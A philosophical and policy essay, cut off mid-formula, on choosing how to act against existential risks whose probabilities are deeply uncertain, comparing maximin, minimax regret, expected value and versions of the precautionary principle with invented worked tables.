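# How societies should act on existential risks whose probability cannot be estimated well

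## Catastrophes without reliable probabilities, and the rules for choosing

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of prospects from which humanity would never recover. The usual examples are a large asteroid impact, all-out nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Scientists can use past records to estimate the probability of a few of these dangers, but they have no such basis for most of them. Experts who look at the same facts disagree about whether disaster is likely, and sometimes about whether it is possible. Governments must still decide what to permit, forbid and fund. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about how governments should make these decisions, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they dispute which rule a society should follow when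 the facts are not enough to settle the choice.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classifies dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, which may be one person, a locality or all of humankind. Intensity is how badly the danger would harm them, and losses are either endurable, meaning the victims can recover, or terminal. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal. Its outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He therefore excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity could eventually recover from either, though the nuclear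 exchange could be terminal for the cities attacked.

Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, added three others: a civilisation that permanently collapses or stagnates, one that reaches technological maturity in an irremediably flawed form, and one that reaches maturity in good condition but then ruins its prospects. Which futures count as flawed depends on one's values, and most of the debate has focused on extinction. Writers on public policy often prefer a wider category. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, defines catastrophic risks as threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. He treats existential risks together with the rest because measures against catastrophe will generally guard against extinction too.

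### Risk and deep uncertainty

The term "existential risk" uses "risk" in its loose everyday sense. Economists have a narrower sense, which goes back to Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot, and he wanted uncertainty understood "in a sense radically distinct from the familiar notion of Risk". Anyone can work out the chances for a fair die from the symmetry of the cube, and an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting how many similar houses burned in past years. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because his situation is "in a high degree unique" and he has no similar cases to count. An insurer with ten thousand houses on its books knows roughly how many will burn, though not which ones, and can treat the losses as a fixed cost,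 whereas the manufacturer has no such group over which to spread his loss.

John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is only moderately so. The prospect of a European war is uncertain, as are the price of copper twenty years ahead and the date at which a new invention will become obsolete. On such matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever ..." The war came within three years, a reminder that a chance nobody can calculate need not be small. Bostrom makes the same point about existential risk, arguing that difficulty in quantifying a danger is no sign that it is negligible.

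People face deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty, when they can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach well-founded probabilities to them. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, notes that "deep uncertainty" is the climate scientists' term and that decision theorists call something closely related "ambiguity". Deep uncertainty has no sharp boundary with either ordinary risk or ignorance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes bounded uncertainty, where one knows only that a probability lies between, say, 10% and 20%. The narrower the band, the closer the situation comes to ordinary risk. Under ignorance, people cannot even name the harms. Bostrom's list of possible catastrophes includes an entry for this case, "Something unforeseen".

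A danger can be existential without being deeply uncertain. According to an estimate that Bostrom cited in 2002, a body at least one kilometre across strikes the Earth about once in half a million years, and human extinction would probably take a larger one, of three to ten kilometres. These figures are rough, but they can be used to estimate risk, as a fire insurer uses the frequency of fires. Bostrom suspects that most of the existential risk of the coming century comes from new technologies, in speculative scenarios for which no rigorous statistical or scientific method yields a precise probability. Deep uncertainty also occurs where nobody's survival is at stake, as with the price of copper.

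People can still state a subjective probability, a number that expresses a degree of belief. Knight accepted that businessmen form such estimates all the time, and even estimate how good their estimates are, but he called it "fatally misleading" to treat the result as an objective chance. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Sunstein quotes, doubted that the number was worth having. One could press a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but he doubted that anyone would act on the answer.

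Bostrom replies, in effect, that we can only act on risk as judged from what we know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but he counts the test as the first human-made existential risk because of what people knew then. Phillips-Robins goes further and argues that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking.

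### What is special about extinction

Humans have never gone extinct, so there is no frequency data from which to estimate the probability that they will. Bostrom infers from humanity's survival of asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards over hundreds of thousands of years that such hazards are unlikely to cause its extinction in the next hundred. This inference does not extend to new dangers. Even with a well-founded probability, societies could not insure against extinction, because there is only one humanity and insurance relies on premiums from many policyholders to compensate the few who suffer a loss.

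Knight's view of single cases is awkward for anyone who cites him in support of a special rule for unmeasurable chances. He remarked that when only a single instance is at issue, it makes no difference to conduct whether the chance can be measured. He thought hardly any decision is isolated in that way, except when a man's whole fortune or his life is at stake. Extinction looks like the same exception on the largest scale. However, Knight was describing how individuals behave, not how governments should.

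Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, and that experience shaped today's institutions for handling them and most people's intuitions about danger. Bostrom concludes that this reactive approach of waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is "unworkable" for existential risks, and that society would instead need foresight and a willingness to act decisively before the harm occurs. This is true of the final disaster, but smaller failures of the same kind might come first and teach the lesson with less harm. Much of the disagreement about precaution is about whether they would.

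The costs of prevention fall now, on identifiable people, while the benefits come later and go to everyone. Economists call such benefits public goods, and markets supply too little of them because each beneficiary would rather let others pay. Bostrom observes that reductions in existential risk are global public goods, so nations as well as firms can wait for others to act. Phillips-Robins reports from political science that voters do not reward leaders for spending money today to prevent a disaster half a century away. Success is also hard to see, since a catastrophe that a society has averted looks just like one that was never going to happen. These are good reasons to expect too little prevention, but they do not show how much would be enough or how to tell a neglected danger from an imaginary one.

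### Four possible responses

Phillips-Robins begins with a policymaker who faces a new technology, or a line of research into novel pathogens, that some experts think could cause a catastrophe. Leaving aside combinations, she can do nothing, ban the activity, set safety limits on it, or leave it alone and prepare society for the harm. If she sets limits, she must also decide which ones.

A policymaker can restrict the dangerous activity through a ban, a moratorium or a licence with strict conditions. She doesn't need to know exactly how the harm would come about, only which activity would cause it and how to enforce the rule. Society loses whatever good the activity would have done. Restriction is useless against natural hazards because there is no activity to restrict.

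Targeted preparation means measures against one named threat, so its value depends on how well a society has identified the threats it faces. For example, astronomers search the sky for asteroids, and if they find one on a collision course with Earth early enough, engineers would have a good chance of diverting it with a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb. When Bostrom described this in 2002, astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially hazardous bodies, so cataloguing the rest was an obvious and fairly inexpensive next step.

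Building general capacity avoids that weakness. The term covers wealth, knowledge, competent institutions and other resources that help against many threats, including ones nobody has thought of. The idea is old. Knight listed greater control over the future and greater power to predict it among the ways of meeting uncertainty, and he tied both to "the general progress of civilization". But the same progress produces some of the dangers. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, for pest control, and produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

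A regulator can also let the activity continue and monitor it. Sunstein points out that ignorance sometimes turns into uncertainty over time, and uncertainty into measurable risk, which may be a reason to wait. Circular A-4, which guides regulatory analysis in American federal agencies, expressly allowed an agency to defer a decision until it had better data, at least in the version in force until 2023, but also warned that delay has costs. An agency without enough data to decide will usually be unable to estimate those costs either.

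Schools of thought differ in how they choose among these four courses of action, and a school need not always favor the same one. Someone who weighs expected losses against costs, for example, might recommend any of the four, depending on the numbers.

### Three rules and an invented table

Suppose that a society is considering a single technology, and that the danger from it is either absent or real. The values in the following table are invented to show how the rules work. A value of 100 is the best available future, and 0, for now, is extinction. The table omits targeted preparation. Where such preparation fits the threat, its row would look like the one for general capacity, but with a higher value under "danger real".

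| Invented values | Danger absent | Danger real | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Build general capacity | 95 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Restrict | 65 | 60 | 60 | 35 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are 0, 30 and 60, so a society following maximin restricts. People use the rule under deep uncertainty because it needs no probabilities, though John Rawls, its best-known defender, confined it to special conditions. The choice depends only on the worst outcomes, so the society would still restrict if carrying on yielded 10,000 instead of 100 when the danger is absent.

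Restriction has a worst outcome of 60 only because the table leaves out other ways the world could end. Bostrom argues that no option reduces the chance of extinction to zero, since for all anyone knows, a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago is about to arrive. If the table included such possibilities, every option would have the same worst outcome, and maximin would favour whatever is best if the end is near, such as partying. Bostrom's own rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, which puts probabilities back into the decision. Anyone who wants to keep maximin needs a test of which dangers are credible enough to include in the table.

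Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in each state of the world. The shortfall is the option's regret, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the danger is absent, the best result is 100, and the regrets are 0 for carrying on, 5 for general capacity and 35 for restriction. If the danger is real, the best result is 60, and the regrets are 60, 30 and 0. The largest regret is therefore 60 for carrying on, 30 for general capacity and 35 for restriction, so the rule selects general capacity. Manski describes the criterion as minimising the maximum distance from optimality, and with Aleksey Tetenov he has recommended it for choosing between medical treatments. They objected to the usual statistical tests partly because these control how often a doctor errs without accounting for how much the patient loses by the error.

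Like maximin, the rule needs no probabilities, but it is less one-sided because it also counts the losses from unnecessary caution as regret. However, its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Removing "carry on" makes general capacity and restriction tie, with a largest regret of 30 each, although neither option has changed.

Expected value does need a probability. Write *p* for the probability that the danger is real. Each option's value is then the sum of its two outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of its state:

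- Carry on: 100(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 100 − 100*p*
- Build general capacity: 95(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 95 − 65*p*
- Restrict: 65(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 65 − 5*p*

Carrying on and building general capacity are worth the same when 5 = 35*p*, at a probability of about 14%. General capacity and restriction are worth the same when 30 = 60*p*, at 50%. Below 14% the society should carry on, between 14% and 50% it should build general capacity, and above 50% it should restrict. At 30%, for instance, carrying on is worth 70, building general capacity 75.5 and restriction 63.5.

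Keynes was describing this procedure when he wrote of a "Benthamite calculation" of advantages and disadvantages, "each multiplied by its appropriate probability, waiting to be summed". He thought that practical people who are compelled to act behave as though they had done this calculation when they have not. The table suggests that they may need less precise probabilities than he supposed. A society that knows only that *p* lies between 1% and 10% should carry on, and one that can place it between 20% and 40% should build capacity. Uncertainty within a known range is a problem only when the range crosses a threshold where the best choice changes, as a range from 5% to 60% does.

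One old proposal is to treat every possibility as equally likely when the probabilities are unknown. Here that would put *p* at 50%, where capacity and restriction tie at 62.5 each. Sunstein rejects the proposal as arbitrary, because people who have no information about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal. In the table, for example, dividing "danger real" into a fast and a slow version would raise the probability of danger under this rule from a half to two thirds, without any new evidence.

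### Two changes to the numbers

Many philosophers would call the assumed value of zero for extinction far too mild. Derek Parfit, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second destroys all the history that might have followed. Suppose extinction counts as −900 instead. The expected value of carrying on becomes 100 − 1,000*p*, which equals that of general capacity when 5 = 935*p*, so the lower threshold drops from about 14% to about 0.5%. Maximin still favours restriction and minimax regret still favours general capacity. Only the expected-value rule is affected, and few people would trust themselves to distinguish between probabilities near its new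 threshold.

The upper threshold stays at 50% only because the table assumes that general capacity always averts extinction, which may be false. The 30 could equally represent a 50% chance of 60 and a 50% chance of extinction, valued at 0. If extinction is instead valued at −900, that gamble is worth −420. General capacity is then the best choice only between about 1% and 6%, and restriction is best above that. Restriction also becomes the minimax-regret choice.

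For the second change, return the value of extinction to 0 and suppose that general capacity doesn't help when the danger is real, so its value in that case falls from 30 to 0. Wealth and good institutions might not help against a threat that moves too fast for them. Building capacity is then never the best choice, because it does worse than carrying on if the danger is absent and no better if it is real. Its largest regret rises to 60, so restriction becomes the minimax regret choice. To maximize expected value, the society should now carry on if the probability of danger is below about 37% and restrict if it is higher. If extinction also counts as −900, whether or not the society has built capacity, this threshold falls to about 3.5%.

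No one has figures like these that all sides would accept for an actual danger, and views on existential risk differ over nearly every cell of the table. There are four main disagreements. The first is whether anyone can estimate the probability well enough to guide policy, when the threshold that matters may be 14% or 0.5%. The second is whether a society that carried on would get a warning in time to change course before the loss was final. The third is whether general capacity protects against particular catastrophes, or whether the 30 in the table should be a 0. The fourth is how much societies have lost by taking precautions against dangers that proved to be absent, and how often those who gave the warnings have been right.

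## The case for precaution

Most governments endorsed precaution on paper in 1992, when they adopted a declaration at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Under its Principle 15, where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a state may not cite the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is the best-known version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof of a grave danger does not justify delaying action against it. Past failures explain much of its appeal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent the harm.

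Principle 15 is a weak version of the precautionary principle. It rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but a government can still object to the cost. Strong versions make uncertainty itself a reason to act. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, whether or not the damage would be serious or irreversible. They also put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. The 1982 United Nations World Charter for Nature went at least as far, with a provision that activities should not proceed until their potential adverse effects are fully understood. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) called the weak versions "unobjectionable and important" and criticized only the strong ones.

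When the evidence is inconclusive, the side that bears the burden of proof loses. Quiggin (2004), in *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, observes that people in a liberal society may normally do as they wish until someone shows that they endanger others. Scientific convention also puts the burden on those who claim an effect, since researchers treat a false claim of an effect as a worse mistake than a missed one. That convention is sensible when saying nothing is safe, but a regulator must either permit or forbid, and has no such safe option. Quiggin sees no general reason to think it safer for her to assume that there is no effect.

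In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argued that the precautionary principle already obliges states under international law to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. The Rio Declaration alone could not establish this duty, because it is not a treaty and its Principle 15 concerns the environment. Their argument therefore depends on whether the precautionary principle has become binding and extends beyond the environment. Even if it has, a duty modelled on Principle 15 would require only cost-effective measures, and a state that thought the danger remote could claim that it had already taken them. Using the legal principle to justify costly restrictions would also require an argument that existential risks deserve special treatment.

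### Ruin accumulates

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, and four co-authors made an argument for precaution in 2014 that starts from the arithmetic of repeated exposure. Suppose that an activity has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying civilisation for good. The chance of surviving two years is 0.999 × 0.999, and the chance of surviving *n* years is 0.999ⁿ. That is still about 90% after a century, but it falls to about 37% after 1,000 years. The chance of ruin is then about 63%, and it approaches certainty if the activity goes on long enough. Risks also accumulate across activities. A society that runs ten independent risks of this size has about a 63% chance of ruin within a century, though a regulator who looked at each risk separately might have thought 0.1% a year acceptable.

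A firm that suffers an ordinary loss this year may make the money back next year, so it can reasonably compare its average gains with its average losses. After ruin, there are no later gains to include in the average. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that comparing costs and benefits is the wrong method where ruin is possible.

They limit this conclusion to systemic harms, which can spread through a whole system on which everyone depends, and they include genetically modified crops in this class. Without the limit, the conclusion would forbid driving, since every driver risks death. A fatal crash does not spread to other people, so a government can count deaths across millions of drivers and weigh them against the benefits of travel. If a harm spreads to everyone, nobody is left unharmed to begin the recovery. Sunstein wrote in 2024 that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look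 badly out of date as examples of uncertain catastrophe.

The argument has some force even if nobody knows the yearly probability. Taleb and his co-authors write that "a lack of observations of explicit harm does not show absence of hidden risks", which follows from the same arithmetic. An activity with a 0.1% yearly risk of disaster has a 90% chance of passing a century without one, so a century of safe use is poor evidence that the risk is zero.

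However, the 63% depends on the risk staying the same for a thousand years. If people instead learned to halve it every century, the total chance of ruin over all future time would be only about 18%. That is still alarming, but it is not close to certainty, and it depends on the starting figure. The argument is therefore stronger against living with a permanent risk of extinction than against running a risk for a limited time. It is especially weak when the risky activity also reduces some other risk, since the same arithmetic applies to the dangers a society faces by abstaining.

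### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends precaution with the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a 2006 essay, he imagines a choice between two options. Option A will either bring you $100 or get you shot. Option B will bring you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might well take A. But if you had no idea what the chance was, B would look like the sensible choice, and maximin selects B.

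Gardiner then asks why the rule is sensible here when it is foolish in many other cases. He draws on John Rawls, who used maximin to choose principles of justice for people who do not know what position in society they will occupy. Rawls thought the rule appropriate when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. He thought the case for it was strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, and says that society should take precautions against the worst case when all four conditions are met.

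Gardiner's conditions fix a problem with the invented table in the previous section, where maximin preferred a guaranteed 60 points from restriction even to a chance of 10,000 from carrying on. Gardiner's principle applies only when people care little about gains above the minimum, and anyone who could gain another 9,940 points would care about them. Even the 40 points at stake in the original table may be too many for the principle to apply. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. The principle would then cover extinction whatever the benefits of carrying on, but only for people who already agree that no benefit could compensate for a risk of extinction.

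Gardiner believes that climate change meets the conditions. The climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions, though it is large. Sunstein replies that a society following maximin would immediately spend an enormous amount on reducing emissions, which would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty, and that regulators cannot ignore these effects. He also suspects that the principle is trivial where it clearly holds, because a society that can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe at almost no cost doesn't need a philosophical principle to justify doing so.

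Sunstein rejects economists' more familiar complaint that maximin would suit only someone infinitely averse to risk. Calling a choice infinitely risk-averse assumes that the chooser knows the probabilities and ignores them, but Gardiner's principle is for people who don't know them. I think the serious objection is how much precaution would require society to give up. There is little doubt that extinction is unacceptable, so whether Gardiner's principle applies depends mainly on the size of that loss. A ban on an experiment to make a virus more transmissible could meet his conditions if the experiment promised only modest knowledge. A ban on advanced AI would be much harder to justify under them, since Sunstein expects it to sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

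### Sunstein's principle and his doubts

Despite these criticisms, Sunstein has a precautionary principle of his own. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, held that when catastrophic outcomes are possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians delay without justification when the costs of a precaution fall now and its benefits arrive in the distant future. And uncertainty differs from risk. Someone who always maximises expected value could accept the points about psychology and politics, treating the principle as a correction for predictable mistakes. Only the appeal to uncertainty takes him further. (Sunstein has a companion principle for irreversible harms, which rests on the value of keeping options open.)

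By 2024 he was less sure how much precaution uncertainty could justify. He imagines a society with as many as a thousand hazards that might be catastrophic, all of unknown probability, and as many others that would be extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of occurring. The society can eliminate any hazard at a high price. If it follows maximin, it will spend its money on the possible catastrophes first, and eliminating even one may leave nothing to prevent the harms that are almost certain to happen. Existential risks can raise the same difficulty, since Bostrom's catalogue lists many of them.

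Sunstein proposes that officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much society loses by avoiding it. Both questions are about the size of outcomes, so officials can often answer them without probabilities. Suppose a new technology would at best yield $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million a year. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, favours a ban. Sunstein would probably allow the technology, because the possible loss is small and the possible gain is large. If the possible gain were $10 million and the possible loss $2 billion, he would probably restrict it. He finds indirect support in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose a principle for distributing goods. Most participants wanted to maximise the average, provided nobody fell below a decent minimum.

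This works least well when both numbers are huge, which is how many people see advanced AI. Sunstein admits that no simple rule can be defended in the hardest cases and that somebody must exercise judgement. His own judgement leans towards precaution. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. If society ends up taking too many of them, he writes, "well, so be it". This is a considerable concession from a critic of the strong principle, though he calls such precaution prudent and does not claim that rationality requires it.

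### Paralysis, imaginary dooms and the price of precaution

The best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle is still the one Sunstein made in 2002. He argued that the principle forbids everything, including the precautions it calls for, because regulation creates risks too. A cautious drug regulator protects some patients from harmful medicines but deprives others of medicines that would have saved them. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. The expense of regulation may also cause deaths by making people poorer, since richer people tend to be healthier.

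Sunstein uses arsenic in American drinking water to show that a regulator who must avoid every possible risk to health can neither keep the existing limit nor lower it. Keeping the limit at 50 parts per billion might, in the worst case, cause over 100 deaths a year. Lowering it to 10 would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Some economists have estimated that every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death through lost income, which would mean nearly 30 deaths a year from the stricter limit. Other estimates run as high as $50 million per death, and Sunstein does not vouch for any of them. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher water bills would drive people to private wells, which contain more arsenic. Sunstein suspects that the precautionary principle seems workable only because people look at some of the risks and overlook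 the rest.

The philosopher Daniel Steel's answer is to require consistency, which means that a version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution must not also condemn it. Suppose a government wants to ban nuclear plants because they might cause a catastrophe in some scientifically plausible way. It must then ask whether the coal plants that replace them might cause one in an equally plausible way. If they might, that version of the principle cannot justify the ban, and the government has to use a version that applies only to graver harms or requires better evidence. Steel also requires proportionality, which means in part that a society should achieve its chosen level of precaution at the lowest cost.

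I think this shows that the paralysis objection doesn't hold in general. If the principle covers only existential catastrophes, it excludes most of Sunstein's counter-risks, such as higher water bills. But the objection still applies when both courses carry an existential risk. Research on dangerous pathogens might start the worst pandemic in history or supply the vaccine that stops it, and applying the principle consistently gives no reason to choose either course until somebody compares the two dangers.

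Neil Manson, also a philosopher, objected in 2002 to versions of the principle that apply to any catastrophe, however speculative. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough, people can demand any sacrifice to prevent one they have imagined, and others can imagine a catastrophe that the sacrifice would cause. Defenders reply that a threat must meet a threshold of plausibility, similar to Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic. In David Resnik's version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, society should take reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, judged by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, precedent and analogy with known cases. Plausibility in this sense differs from probability, so a scientist may find a threat plausible and still think it will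 almost certainly never happen.

Sunstein points out that applying such a threshold still involves probability, because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged it very improbable. That is true, but the judgement is coarse, and people can often sort threats into the credible and the fanciful without being able to put a number on either. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, raises the harder question of where to set the threshold. Advocates of action on existential risk care about doubtful dangers because the harm would be so great, so it seems odd for them to ignore some dangers for being doubtful. He has asked why they do not all attend mass, since a small chance of eternal torment would seem to call for the same treatment. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes on existential risk, answered that the evidence for hell is much poorer than the evidence for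 the dangers he has in mind. Munthe accepts that one might set a standard of evidence, but thinks the only basis for choosing it is how much effort society ought to spend on clarifying remote possibilities, which was the original question.

A government facing an existential risk can nearly always learn more before it decides, and because the possible loss is total, learning more always seems worthwhile. Each such risk would then use up all of a society's resources. Munthe calls this problem the black hole challenge. What a society gives up for precaution he calls the price of precaution, which includes the direct cost of investigating, any risks that the investigation creates, and the benefits that people forgo while they wait. Steel's demand for the lowest cost does not solve the problem, since it leaves open how much precaution to take.

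Munthe's first way out is to look for an option that is "good enough". A society might have ten options for a new crop that could harm ecosystems, ranging from immediate use to permanent prohibition, with longer and longer periods of study in between. If a moderate amount of study would be good enough, doing less is irresponsible, and each further year of delay is much harder to justify. He argues that the standard must be absolute. A compromise between the stakes in each case would fail with existential risks, because the stakes on one side are close to infinite and would dominate the compromise. An absolute standard would allow a society to keep working on clean drinking water and antibiotic resistance instead of neglecting them to fund an escape to other stars. But he admits that he cannot say what the standard is.

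His other suggestion is practical, and he thinks it slightly more promising. Precautionary programmes should have conditions for ending them fixed in advance, even if the exact conditions are somewhat arbitrary, because people are reluctant to begin vast, open-ended projects and reluctant to stop them once they have begun. This is good advice for a research moratorium or a safety review, but it doesn't show how large the budget should be. If the danger persists, someone will also have to decide, when the conditions are met, whether ending the programme is safe.

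### Is the principle incoherent?

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson claimed to prove that the precautionary principle contradicts other principles that reasonable people accept. Stewart (2024) extends Peterson's two results in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

The simpler result concerns a principle with two clauses. If one option is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other. If they are equally likely to have one, treat them as equally good. Now compare two policies that differ only in their dangers:

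| Invented chances | Permanent collapse | Extinction | Any fatal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Policy Y | 1% | 2% | 3% |

Policies X and Y carry the same total chance of a fatal outcome, so by the principle they are equally good. But suppose that extinction is worse than permanent collapse. Peterson also assumes that an option gets better when probability shifts from a bad outcome to a less bad one. X is then better than Y, which contradicts the principle. A defender can easily avoid the contradiction by dropping the clause about equal chances, which Stewart concedes that advocates of precaution may not want.

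Peterson's other result targets a much weaker principle, which he thought no advocate of precaution could refuse. It rules out an option only if its fatal outcome is as bad as the alternative's, the chances of both are more than negligible, and the option is sufficiently more likely to be fatal. Suppose that a cautious policy carries a 1% chance of extinction and a bold policy carries a 3% chance. If humanity survives, the cautious policy will probably lead to a good future, with a small chance of an excellent one, while the bold policy will probably lead to the excellent one. If a difference of two percentage points is sufficient, the principle rules out the bold policy, however much better the excellent future is. Peterson then adds a condition, which decision theorists call Archimedean, that a large enough improvement in the prospects for good outcomes can make up for some non-negligible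 increase in the chance of a fatal one. He shows that the principle and this condition contradict each other if all options can be ranked and a rule of dominance holds.

Thomas Boyer-Kassem, a philosopher of science, replied that these assumptions exclude the cases for which people want the principle, where they can neither compare all the likelihoods nor rank all the outcomes. Stewart therefore drops the assumptions. He represents deep uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, and counts one event as at least as likely as another only if this holds under every distribution in the set, so many pairs of events cannot be compared. Instead of ranking the options, he assumes only that a decision-maker can say which options in any set are acceptable. Two options may both be acceptable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. He also weakens the trade-off condition, which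 now requires only that in at least one pair of options, the bolder is acceptable despite a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe. He still derives the contradiction, and no longer needs dominance to do so.

The principle conflicts with the trade-off condition because it rules out every bold option of this kind, while the condition sometimes allows one. Stewart's result does not show that precaution is irrational, but it does mean that a defender can no longer blame the conflict on Peterson's assumption that everything can be compared. To keep the principle in this form, she has to drop the trade-off condition entirely and refuse every such increase in the chance of extinction, whatever society would gain by accepting it. Some people would accept this, but it means forgoing even gains in health and safety that fall short of preventing extinction.

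She can also keep both kinds of reasoning and apply them in order. Paul Bartha and his co-authors, among them Steel, put avoiding catastrophe first and use expected value to choose among the remaining options. Stewart examines the reverse order, in which a society first discards any option that does not have the highest expected value on at least one of the probabilities the evidence allows, then chooses the remaining option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the previous section's table, if the probability of danger lies between 5% and 60%, each of the three options is best for some probability in that range, so none is discarded. Their lowest expected values, at 60%, are 40 for carrying on, 56 for general capacity and 62 for restriction, so the society restricts. If the range is 5% to 40%, restriction is never best and is discarded, and the society chooses general capacity, whose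 lowest expected value is 69, over carrying on, whose lowest is 60. The rule gives an answer where expected value alone gave none because the probability was known only as a range, and it leads to restriction only when the evidence allows a high enough probability of danger.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, replaces the absolute rule with an approach that allows trade-offs. She argues that reasonable people may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify, and that when we don't know the risk attitude of someone we are choosing for, we should assume the most cautious one that is still reasonable. For example, a driver needs his passengers' permission to drive with broken seat belts, but not to arrive late because he was mending them. We do not know how future people feel about risk, so policies that mainly affect them should be very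 cautious.

In Buchak's illustration, unrestricted emissions carry a 5% chance of drastic warming, which has a value of −10,000 for future people, and otherwise yield a value of 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance to 1% but yields 0 if drastic warming doesn't occur. The expected value is −25 without limits and −100 with them, so limits are the worse choice by ordinary expected value. Buchak suggests a cautious weighting that gives the worst 5% of outcomes 12% of the weight. The values then become roughly −764 without limits and −248 with them, making limits the better choice. She regards maximin as unreasonable because it gives no weight to better outcomes, and she shows that her approach satisfies Peterson's conditions.

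Her method needs probabilities, so it helps less under deep uncertainty. It also fits extinction less well than climate change. Her argument depends on what future people could complain about, and after an extinction there would be no future people. Those alive at the time could still complain, and there may be many of them, but a defender of precaution who also wants to count the generations that would never be born will need a further argument.

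### Unknown unknowns

The arguments so far assume that people can at least name the catastrophe. Quiggin bases his case for precaution on the possibilities people leave out. Every formal decision model omits something, and he proposes that the resulting estimates are usually too optimistic, most so where people understand the problem least. Planners who evaluate a project on a single best projection have typically overestimated its returns, because the projection omits unlikely setbacks and bad interactions between them. If Quiggin is right, a society that always chooses the option with the highest estimated benefit will be biased towards the options it understands worst. He therefore treats precaution as a constraint on how people make decisions, to correct for this bias, and not as a rule that selects the option.

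In 2013 Quiggin and Simon Grant applied the idea to a choice between a well-understood option and one whose results depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". They argued that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis based only on known risks will make the less familiar option look better than it is. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, turn this into a calculation. They add a residual possibility, "none of the above", to the list of known ones and give each possibility a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously the decision-maker takes it. The weights are not probabilities and need not sum to one. Nobody can say what would happen in the residual case, but the decision-maker may be able to put bounds on how much better the safe option would do in it.

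Write *A* for the weighted advantage of the unfamiliar option over all the known possibilities, *m* for the weight of the residual one, and *L* and *U* for the least and the most by which the safe option might do better there. If a society compares weighted sums, then:

- it should choose the safe option if *m* × *L* is greater than *A*;
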